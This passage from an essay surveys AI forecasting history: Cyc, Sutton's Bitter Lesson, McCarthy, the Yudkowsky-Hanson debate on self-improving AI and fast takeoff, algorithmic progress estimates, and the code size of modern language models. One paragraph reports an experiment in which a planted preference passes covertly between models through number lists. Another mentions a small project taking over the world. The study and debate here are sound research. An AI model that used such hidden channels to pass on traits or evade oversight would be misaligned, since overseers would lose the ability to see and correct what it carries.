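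This solved the problem with Rex, but most everyday rules fail in many situations. For example, you can see a person's nose but not their heart, except in the dark or during heart surgery. The engineers first gave each statement a numerical certainty, but abandoned this because dozens of people were inventing numbers for a huge number of rules. They also sorted statements into contexts, so that vampires could exist in the context of Dracula but not in the real world. But somebody had to state each context's assumptions and work out which statements could safely move from one context to another. By 2010, a version of Cyc for researchers had more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels deep in a hierarchy. Jordi Conesa and colleagues found that even a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right context for a new statement.

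Cyc's reasoning program also grew, from two specialized reasoning methods in 1986 to more than 1,100 by 2022, according to Lenat. His team switched off the most general method in 2010 because the system ran faster without it. This counts against the idea that knowledge was the only thing missing.

### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that his team had spent 100 person-years entering about a million statements on roughly 100,000 concepts. He expected the program to start learning from text around then. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

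| Year of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Under a million frames, 200 person-years, $50 million | 2,000 person-years and $200 million, still incomplete |
| 1995 | Learning from text begins in the mid-1990s | People continued to supply most of the common sense |
| 2001 | 100 million statements by 2007 | About 30 million by 2022 |

(A frame holds many statements, so the sizes in the first and last rows aren't directly comparable.)

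Cyc did earn money. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc found a possible case of insider dealing. It learned from an organizational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and inferred that they knew each other. The project also had outside admirers, including the economist Robin Hanson. But it had no notable results on public benchmarks, and more ordinary software could also have handled its known commercial uses.

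The failure is informative because the attempt was serious. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules, considers Lenat the first person "to try really hard" to make the rule-based approach work (Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950-2023*).

### Right about breadth, wrong about the order

Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a generally intelligent program would need very broad knowledge. Language models became useful for almost any subject after developers trained them on almost every subject. Given a description of a rusty Chevrolet, a current model can offer helpful advice about rust instead of diagnosing measles.

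The objectors were wrong that people had to encode the knowledge first. Discussing sentences like the one about the police, Lenat wrote in 1995 that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions". The computer scientist Hector Levesque later proposed a test made of such sentences. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that a neural network pretrained on ordinary text, then trained further on similar puzzles, answered about 90% of a standard set correctly.

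Text can teach facts it doesn't state, and it was a mistake to assume otherwise. Hardly anyone writes that dead people stay dead, but people in biographies don't write letters after they die. A model that predicts text well has to learn this pattern and its exceptions, such as ghost stories, and nobody has to sort the sentences into contexts for it.

Cyc's size was probably not its main problem. If each of Cyc's 30 million statements links three terms from a vocabulary of a million, each takes about 60 bits, and together they take 1.8 billion. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters could store about as much as Cyc. Microsoft's phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, resolved 73% of a harder set of pronoun puzzles in 2023, where guessing would give 50%.

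Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed only that hand-coding was the fastest method "in the 80's", when there was no web to train on and computers were far too slow. They also said they were less sure of their timetable than of their claim about breadth.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, drew a general rule from this kind of failure in a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, so they build in what they know. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress later levels off, while computing gets cheaper and the general methods catch up. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

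Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and Lenat would have agreed. But Sutton drew the opposite conclusion from Lenat. He argued that because the contents are so complex, researchers should build only the methods that can find them.

His four cases support him to different degrees:

- **Chess.** Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. But it also judged positions by about 8,000 features that its designers had chosen. The strongest version of Sutton's case came twenty years later, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules by playing against itself.
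- **Go.** Researchers spent decades trying to avoid search by using human knowledge. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, still learned partly from human games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero used none and beat that version 100 games to 0.
- **Speech.** Sutton contrasted programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract with statistical methods, which won. The history is messier than this. Harpy, the most successful program in the American defense research agency's speech project of the 1970s, searched a network that engineers had compiled from hand-written rules of grammar and pronunciation. Statistical methods took over in the following decade.
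- **Vision.** Programmers used to tell computers to look for edges or particular shapes. Deep networks learn their own features, although the convolutional networks Sutton had in mind assume that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had conceded part of this in 1987. They wrote that a large enough gain in speed might be enough, without more knowledge, for a few tasks with a fixed goal, such as beating all humans at chess or understanding speech in real time.

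Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, replied to Sutton within days, arguing that human ingenuity had moved into designing the networks and collecting and labeling the data. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, pointed out that learning works best where data are plentiful or a simulator can produce more. Driving in traffic, unlike Go, has no perfect simulator.

A further weakness is that the lesson doesn't help anyone choose among general methods. Evolutionary search and Boltzmann machines are general too, but they gained far less from extra computing power than backpropagation did. The lesson also doesn't specify how long "the long run" is, so a hand-built system that is still ahead never counts against it.

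The most important criticism for Cyc is that training text is itself human knowledge. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 27 trillion words. At 1,000 words an hour and 2,000 hours a year, writing that much would take 13.5 million person-years, almost 7,000 times the labor that went into Cyc. This is an upper estimate, because some of the text is repeated or machine-written. Still, people wrote the knowledge down before machines could learn it. They wrote it for one another in ordinary language, and no programmer had to translate it into logic.

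### Sutton against language models

Sutton doubts the common view that language models are the best example of the bitter lesson. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (April 2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued that human data was running out as a source of progress. They expected the next advances to come from agents that learn mostly by acting and observing the results.

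Sutton said more bluntly that September, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that language models imitate people and have no real goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change the world or give the model feedback on whether an action was right. He added that they don't learn from what happens when they are used. He granted that they use huge amounts of computing, but said they are also built with a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

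Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, answered that animals don't start from nothing either, and called pretraining "our crappy evolution". On this view, human text gives a model roughly what innate structure gives a foal. The record since then fits Karpathy's view somewhat better than Sutton's. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, as Sutton would have hoped, but developers applied it to models that had already learned from text. Go is still a reason not to dismiss Sutton, because human games seemed indispensable for training Go programs until one did without them.

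### Rules that check

Explicit rules are now being used again, this time to check the output of learned systems. A proof checker such as Lean needs only a small set of logical rules and no common sense, and mathematical definitions, unlike everyday ones, have no exceptions. A learned system can therefore propose steps freely and let the checker catch the mistakes. Silver and Sutton's example was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by working with a checker.

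Mathematics has a successful relative of Cyc in Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems in Lean. Hundreds of volunteers have written it, and by 2025 it had grown to around two million lines. AI systems now build on it and do much of the writing. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. reported that its system Gauss had taken three weeks to finish a formal proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, on which human experts had made only partial progress in 18 months. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in 2026 is several times as long as Mathlib was in 2025. Lenat had expected hand-written logic to make it possible for machines to read, but machines learned to read first, and that made it possible for them to write formal logic.

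The same combination works outside mathematics where the rules are already settled. Since 2025, Amazon has offered businesses a tool in which a language model translates a policy document into logical rules, a person reviews them, and a conventional reasoning program checks a chatbot's answers against them. The tool can check whether an employee qualifies for parental leave if the policy is clear and the model has translated the question correctly.

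## The argument that one insight would make intelligence cheap

John McCarthy, who named the field and was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought AI lacked ideas, rather than knowledge, as Lenat believed, or hardware, as Moravec did. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a machine needs an enormous amount of computation to match a person, its designers have not understood how the person does it. His example was Go, which programs of the time played very badly. People divide a position into parts, analyze each part and then work out how the parts interact, but no program could do this.

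According to Moravec, McCarthy used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres quotes a 1978 version with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. McCarthy declined to give a date because nobody can schedule discoveries like Einstein's. In slides from 2004, he answered the question of when human-level AI would arrive with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

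That forecast can't be scored, because nobody can prove that the right program for a 1977 computer doesn't exist. Go is a better test. AlphaGo's designers beat the champion by training neural networks with a great deal of computing, without ever working out how people divide up a position. McCarthy's defenders could correctly reply that the designers still lacked understanding, but they didn't need it to win.

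### Yudkowsky's seed

Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to supply the missing ideas himself. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a "seed AI", a program good enough at programming to improve its own design. The institute estimated on its website in 2001 that its program would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It also rejected the idea that general intelligence would appear if developers simply added enough data or computing power.

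Yudkowsky (2002) rejected the simple-algorithm claim. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, he described a mind as many interdependent subsystems on five levels, from code and the senses up to deliberation. He blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple process behind all of intelligence. He pointed out that knowing a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to build one. He thought the first version of an AI could be primitive as long as it had all the right parts, because it could then help to build the rest. His view that a mind has many parts was close to Minsky's, and he agreed with McCarthy that the obstacle was understanding and that ordinary machines would be enough.

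By 2008 he had stopped giving dates, but he still expected a sudden takeoff. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the blog posts in which he argued this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky compared a self-improving program to an investor. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the total return after t years is just 10 × t. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the rate of return depends on the total so far:

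without reinvestment: y = m × t

with reinvestment: dy/dt = m × y, so y grows in proportion to e^(m × t)

People have improved their tools and science for thousands of years, but they have never been able to use the gains to build themselves a better brain, as a program that understood its own design could. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve the equations for this process in a real AI, but he expected it to either die out or keep growing, like a chain reaction in a pile of uranium. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, there will be ten in total, including the first, before the process dies out, much as Eurisko's did. If each leads to 1.1 more, the process grows until something else stops it. Progress slow enough for people to follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered very unlikely. He therefore expected one program to pull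 far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, an event he called "FOOM".

He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. His reason was that the brain is inefficient, which he also argued in his later criticism of biological anchors. He added that the guess had "no real numbers behind it".

### What he thought of neural networks

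In "Logical or Connectionist AI?" (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the systems usually called "good old-fashioned AI" would not yield general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. One critic nevertheless recalled that in 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still favored symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. After looking up the old exchange, the critic told readers in January 2026 to treat that recollection as unreliable.

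But Yudkowsky had no more faith in neural networks, the method that worked. In another post from 2008, he listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer as fast as a brain and run the most advanced neural networks on it. He conceded that two of the five, duplicating a brain and simulating evolution, would eventually succeed, but made no such concession for neural networks. He also warned that people who build an AI they don't understand have no basis for predicting that it will behave well, and that warning has held up much better than his doubts about neural networks.

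### The debate with Hanson

Hanson asked why a small team's program should do what no small team with good tools had ever done. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build still better ones. The team invented the mouse and publicly demonstrated video conferencing in 1968, but then lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these usually come from a large community. He calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective (2²⁰), and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to outpace the rest of the world.

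In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the LessWrong writer 1a3orn scored the debate, including a live rematch in 2011, from the original text. 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better overall. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human judgments, disagreed on several points in a comment.

| Point | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's score | Christiano's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
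| Cyc | Hopeless | Promising | Yudkowsky | Not scored |
| Computing power | Matters much less than method | Behind most successes | Hanson | Hanson |
| Insights needed | About ten, or fewer | Thousands, mostly small | Leans to Hanson | Not scored |
| Accumulated human content | A good design can skip much of it | Essential | Undecided | Hanson |
| Sharing learned content between systems | Very hard | Easier as designs converge | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
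| Very general designs | Expected | Doubted | No clear prediction | Yudkowsky |

The predictions about Cyc are the easiest to score. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import its contents, but the leading developers have not needed to. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it. He proposed testing a system by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. He thought Cyc might still be able to count. Hanson answered that a person couldn't hold a conversation under those conditions either. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but his test looks less decisive than it did in 2008, because language models start with arbitrary token numbers and can learn a great deal from their patterns alone.

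Yudkowsky argued that nobody could automate a job like biology research without building a mind that could learn many other jobs. He contrasted this with Hanson's view, which he summarized as a world of specialized AIs that trade skills with one another. Today's general-purpose models are much closer to Yudkowsky's picture. He later claimed to have told Hanson that people design cars despite having no "Car Design Cortex", but 1a3orn searched the collected debate and did not find this argument. Yudkowsky did not predict that a general design would be simple. He later said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than he had argued for.

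### Running a mind on a 2008 desktop

1a3orn wrote that anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would have been extremely surprised by the years from 2012 to 2020, when the computing used in training runs doubled every six months. Other commenters defended Yudkowsky by arguing that people could run a language model on a laptop by 2023, so thinking took little computing once somebody had found the right weights. 1a3orn replied that the laptop models were much weaker than the large ones and could not keep learning.

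A good desktop in 2008 had about 8 gigabytes of memory and could read roughly 10 gigabytes a second from it. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes. The computer has to read all 4 gigabytes for each token, so that desktop could have written two or three tokens a second. Current models of that size can hold a conversation and solve many school mathematics problems, which would have astonished people in 2008.

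But nobody could have produced the weights on such a machine. Training the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on its 36 trillion tokens takes

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Even with a graphics card that could do 10¹² operations a second, the desktop would have needed about 55,000 years. The guess about 1996 was much further off. In 2024 the company EXO Labs ran a model with 15 million parameters on a Windows 98 computer at about one token a second. A model that small can write little more than simple children's stories.

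So the same fact supports Yudkowsky on the cost of running a fairly capable system and Hanson on the cost of creating one. The cost of creating one matters more to the original argument, because the small team was supposed to create the mind as well as run it.

### One fact, two scores

The other disagreements between the scorers are similar. They mostly accept the same facts and differ about what the forecast was.

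Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much accumulated content intelligence requires. Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, as strong evidence for his side. Hanson called it very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could make quick progress without much content. 1a3orn pointed to harder games, writing that the programs for both StarCraft II and Dota 2 had needed human data to get started. That is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program. OpenAI's Dota program learned by playing against itself, although people scripted some of its choices, such as which items to buy. Language models are much more general than these programs, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. This favors Hanson, as Christiano said. But Hanson had praised Cyc for content that people entered by hand, and a forecaster who took his advice in 2008 would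 have invested in the wrong project.

The dispute over sharing is harder to judge. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs that had each formed a concept of an apple would have thoughts "written in a different language", even if they ran the same code. Hanson expected designs to converge, as car designs had, and sharing to get easier. Designs did converge, mostly on the transformer, and an improvement to the transformer can help with text, images and sound. 1a3orn therefore sided with Hanson. Christiano sided with Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch. Another commenter objected to 1a3orn's comparison, saying that what Yudkowsky meant by a mind's source code corresponds to a network's weights, and that one network's weight changes are useless to another.

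Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether models have private languages. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if the two had started from the same or nearly the same weights. That looks very much like Yudkowsky's private language. In the same year Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell learned to translate between the internal codes that different models use for text, without matched examples, which suggests that the languages have a lot in common. Developers usually avoid the problem by training a weaker model on a stronger model's written answers, so the models share content in ordinary language, as people do.

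1a3orn cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes. A commenter replied that the main difference was more computing power. A public contest gives cleaner evidence for Hanson's view that progress comes from many small improvements. Starting in 2024, programmers competed to train a small network to the level of the smallest GPT-2 model as fast as possible on eight chips. In less than a year they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. They did so through about twenty successive records, none of which saved much more than a third of the remaining time.

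Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, assessed Yudkowsky's forecasts more broadly in 2022. He revisited the 2001 timetable and observed that nobody seemed to have built anything significant on the 2002 design. He thought the arguments that a basement project could take over the world with the computers of the 2000s had never justified much confidence. He was also not very impressed with Hanson, who had liked Cyc and expected minds to need many separate modules, but he judged Hanson closer to the truth on computing and data.

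Unusually for a forecaster, Yudkowsky had said in advance what would count against him. One such outcome was that researchers would push a program fairly smoothly up to average human ability, perhaps with huge amounts of hardware, while the program understood too little to help them. He thought this unlikely, and said it would be a mark against him "to some degree". It describes the years up to about 2024 well. He ruled out a program that kept improving smoothly past the smartest people without ever gaining insight into its own workings. That test is still open, since systems like AlphaEvolve have begun to improve parts of their own training. Christiano, too, thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the questions, because Yudkowsky expected things to change a lot once AI was doing the research.

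### Measuring better methods

Researchers have since measured how much improved methods are worth compared with more hardware. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less computing. In his 2004 slides, McCarthy said flatly that there was no "Moore's law" for AI, but there now seems to be something like one.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early estimate by counting how many operations it took to train newer networks to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The number had fallen 44-fold since 2012, or about five and a half halvings. A commenter on 1a3orn's post compared this with the growth in computing per training run. Doubling every six months for eight years makes 16 doublings, a factor of about 65,000. Counted in doublings, better methods therefore contributed only about a quarter of the combined gain.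 Another commenter objected that a saving on one image task is not a general gain in efficiency, and likened the estimate to compressing one picture with a series of better programs and calling the result progress in software.

For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law much like DeepMind's, except that each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. The yearly increase that best fits the data is their estimate of algorithmic progress. They found that the computing needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, whereas Cotra had assumed two to three years in her biological anchors. Even so, they found that growth in computing had contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods had.

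Suppose a developer wants to match GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer can pay for all that computing now or wait for better methods. After 21 months, at one halving every eight months, the requirement falls to

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2^(21/8) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek released its V3 model 21 months after GPT-4. V3 used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

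6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The agreement is partly luck, since V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests. DeepSeek's savings also came from several refinements, including less precise arithmetic and a more compact way of storing what the model has already read. Over the same 21 months, the computing used in the largest training runs would have risen about 17-fold if it grew fivefold a year. The new methods (a factor of 6.2) and the larger gain from new hardware (a factor of 17) would together let a developer train a model that would have taken about 100 times GPT-4's computing with the old methods.

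### Gains that appear only at scale

The calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing for everyone. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took Ho's estimate as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, then removed the main innovations of those years from small models, one at a time, to measure the effect of each. Together these accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving well over 99% of the estimated gain unaccounted for.

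Researchers compared transformers with the older long short-term memory networks at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. When they extrapolated this to large models, they could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

Suppose a new design halves the computation needed for a training run of 10¹⁸ operations, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in size. A small laboratory would measure a saving of a factor of 2, but at 10²⁵ operations the factor would be 2 × 2⁷, or 256. Jack Sanderson and colleagues (2025) found methods that help at any size, but in a scaled-down GPT-2 these reduced the computation needed by at most a factor of about 3.5.

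This partly supports Yudkowsky and McCarthy. One idea mattered far more than the rest, and a small group found it with modest equipment. Google's researchers trained the larger of their 2017 transformers in three and a half days on eight chips. But the idea mattered that much only to organizations that could afford enormous training runs, and everyone could read about it. Hanson's calculation also looks good. A factor of 22,000 is a little over 14 doublings, and the whole field took eleven years to achieve it.

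A self-improving program would face the same difficulty if it had to test its ideas at full size. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four leading AI companies to estimate whether more research effort can make up for a lack of computing power. It could in one version of their model, but not in the version that accounted for the rising size of the experiments needed at the frontier. They could not tell from the data which version was right.

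All these figures describe methods people have already found. Steven Byrnes, who revived the basement scenario in 2025, expects it to come from a different, more brainlike kind of AI, and a trend fitted to language models can't rule that out.

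## What is simple and what is complex in a modern AI system

Better methods have made training much cheaper, but the basic learning program is still short. This bears on Michael Nielsen's prediction, in Neural Networks and Deep Learning, that nobody will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines, in any programming language, that implements artificial intelligence. He counted a computer as intelligent only if it matched or exceeded human thinking ability. He also doubted that anyone would find "a really easily-described neural network" that could do it. Language models are the obvious test of both predictions, but the result depends heavily on which parts of the system one counts.

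### Two hundred lines of Python

In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy published a program that trains a small language model and generates text with it. The final version has 200 lines and uses no machine learning library. An earlier version had 243 lines, according to *The Illustrated MicroGPT*. Karpathy calls the program the full algorithmic content of such a model in *microgpt* and adds, "Everything else is just efficiency."

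The training data are 32,033 first names, and the model learns to invent new ones. For each name, the program does the following:

1. **Split the text into tokens.** Each letter is a token, and one more token marks the start and end of a name, which makes 27. "Emma" gives five predictions, one for each letter and one for the end.
2. **Predict the next token.** The program represents each letter and its position by 16 numbers. It then scores how relevant each letter so far is to the next prediction. If two letters score 2 and 0, it converts the scores into shares of 88% and 12% and mixes the information from the two letters in those proportions. This step is called attention. A small network processes the mixture, and the output is a probability for each of the 27 tokens.
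3. **Measure the error.** Averaged over the name, it starts at about 3.3, the result of guessing among 27 tokens.
4. **Adjust the parameters.** The program uses backpropagation to move each of the model's 4,192 parameters a small step.

After training on 1,000 names, which takes about a minute on a laptop, the error is down to about 2.37, and the typical probability of the right token has risen from about 4% to 9%. The program then stops adjusting the parameters and produces names like "kamon", "karai" and "vialan". It can't answer a question or hold a conversation, because it was trained only on names. With a file of city names, it would learn to invent city names instead, with no change to the learning code.

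The size of the network is just a few settings near the top of the program. Apart from the tables for tokens and positions, the number of parameters is 12 × layers × width², where the width is how many numbers represent each token. Karpathy used one layer and a width of 16. OpenAI used 96 layers and a width of 12,288 for GPT-3, and those settings would give

12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹¹

or 174 billion parameters, without making the program any longer. But Karpathy's program does only about 3 million useful operations a second on a laptop. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the laptop would need more than 3 billion years.

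Karpathy's more practical programs are longer. nanoGPT, which trains medium-sized models, is about 600 lines (Willison 2023, *nanoGPT*). nanochat is around 8,000 lines (Willison 2025, *nanochat*) and covers the whole process, from making the tokens to a website where people can chat with the model. In four hours on eight rented Nvidia chips, at a cost of about $100, it can train a model that holds a simple conversation.

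Running a trained model takes even less code. Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* presents a program of about 3,000 bytes that runs GPT-2. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which take up about 500 million bytes, more than 150,000 times the size of the program.

### Counting libraries and chips

Even the 200-line program needs a Python interpreter, which has hundreds of thousands of lines, and an operating system. The core of Linux alone has about 40 million lines. The shorter programs that train larger models also call PyTorch, a library of more than a million lines. Nielsen can't have meant to count all of this, because then no modern program would be under a thousand lines, including one that only prints "hello".

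A better question is whether the libraries contain anything specific to intelligence. Karpathy's program suggests that they contain very little. PyTorch's main job in training is to calculate the slopes, and Karpathy replaced that part with about 40 lines. What the library and the chip provide is speed. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 1,960 tokens a second on each Nvidia H100 chip. That is

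6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1,960 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

or over 100 million times as fast as Karpathy's program on a laptop.

Developers can also change chips without changing the learning method. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained entirely on chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival. Google trains its models on chips of its own design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, but their arrangement contains no facts about grammar or physics. Chip designers do arrange them to suit the algorithm, and researchers in turn prefer networks that run well on the chips.

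So libraries and chips have little effect on whether the learning method can be described briefly, but they greatly affect who can use it. One programmer can write the 200 lines of code, but it takes a large industry to produce the machines that make the code useful.

### Taking an open model apart

The leading companies publish little about their models. Most "open" releases include the parameters but not the training text or the full recipe, as the Instella team points out. A few laboratories disclose enough to compare the main parts:

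| | Olmo 3 32B | Instella-MoE | Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 16 billion | 550 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 32 billion | 2.8 billion | 55 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 5.5 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Approximate pretraining operations | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

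The last row uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token. According to outside estimates, the leading models of 2026 used more than 100 times as much computing as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so their pipelines are probably more elaborate too.

Olmo 3 is the most fully documented model. Its parameters take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each and its training text about 20 terabytes, while Karpathy's program is only about 10 kilobytes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists seven collections of code, two for training the model, three for preparing data and two for testing. The report has 67 authors, compared with eight for the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The final training and testing took 56 days on up to 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. That figure excludes salaries and the experiments on smaller models used to develop the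 training recipe.

Much of the team's work went into choosing the model's training data. After the main pretraining, they trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected material, including many mathematics and programming problems. This was less than 2% of the training text, but in one run it raised the average score on mathematics tests from 48.4 to 66.8.

For post-training, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million worked examples. Other language models had written most of the answers, and programs then removed wrong or incomplete ones. They tested each kind of example by adding it to a small standard mix. Adding examples of following precise instructions raised the score for that skill from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a programming score from 35.4 to 25. Nobody could have calculated this trade-off from the learning rule. They write that the theory of post-training is less developed, so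 they ran each stage several times with different settings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat. They later extended this training from 750 steps to 2,300, which raised the score on a difficult mathematics contest from 72.5% to 78.1%.

Nvidia went further in designing data for particular skills. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 19 broad categories of pretraining text, and some of the new legal material came from templates. One template generates questions about whether the two sides of a lawsuit come from different states, which can decide whether an American federal court may hear the case. Adding the legal data to a smaller model's training raised its average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7. The labor involved resembles Lenat's, although Nvidia's engineers were writing material for a general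 learner instead of rules for a reasoning program.

### Keeping a large run stable

Karpathy's phrase "just efficiency" is too dismissive of what happens at large scale. While training its trillion-parameter model, the Chinese company DeepSeek found that the error sometimes jumped. Going back to an earlier save helped only for a while. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) traces the jumps to extreme values in the layers that send each token to a few "experts", small networks within the larger one. As remedies, the engineers sometimes chose the experts using slightly older parameters, and they kept certain values between −10 and 10. They say they don't fully understand why these remedies work.

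The same model has a new kind of connection between layers, a newer method for updating most of its parameters, and two ways of compressing what it has already read. Many of these additions reduce the computation needed. With a million tokens of text to refer to, the model needs only 27% as many operations per new token as DeepSeek's previous model. Although a mathematician could ignore this saving, a company with a fixed budget can use it to train or run a more capable model.

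Post-training has also become more complicated. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Nvidia did the same with more than ten specialists. This looks a little like Minsky's society of agents, except that the developers merged the specialists into one network.

### A few hundred bytes more

If so much work goes into particular skills, the general learner might contribute less than it seems. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure this. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then ask how short that program can be with access to a trained model's parameters. The length includes the program's code and any data or extra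 parameters it contains, but not standard libraries.

After pretraining alone, the three models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The largest, an Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters, reached 72.2% with the help of a 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes, or a short paragraph of text) and 78.4% with 151 kilobytes. The pretrained parameters were essential. The best score they could get from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo network with random parameters was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the same network after pretraining.

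Nobody can compute the true shortest program, so these figures are upper limits. They also cover only a few fairly simple tasks, and a short program may not be enough for research mathematics. But they suggest that pretraining had already supplied nearly all the information needed, and that the extra instructions mostly made that information easier to use.

Nielsen's first prediction still holds, because nobody has trained a leading model with a thousand-line program. If computing power were unlimited, though, the learning methods for pretraining and reinforcement learning would probably fit within his limit. The data and the choices about it would be harder to shorten. His second prediction looks weaker, because the function that defines Karpathy's network is under 40 lines long and Olmo 3 32B is still a fairly plain transformer. But it hasn't failed yet, since no one has shown that a network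 this plain can match people across most intellectual tasks.

### How much depends on the transformer

If only one specific network design worked, the short program's success would depend largely on a lucky choice. Researchers can test whether other designs also work by training them on the same text with about the same amount of computing.

The main alternative to attention is a running summary. Attention looks back at every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Mamba, a design from 2023, keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained Mamba models and transformers, with 8 billion parameters each, on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The Mamba models matched or beat the transformers on many tests but were worse at tasks that required copying from the text they were given, such as looking up a number in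 a phone book. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

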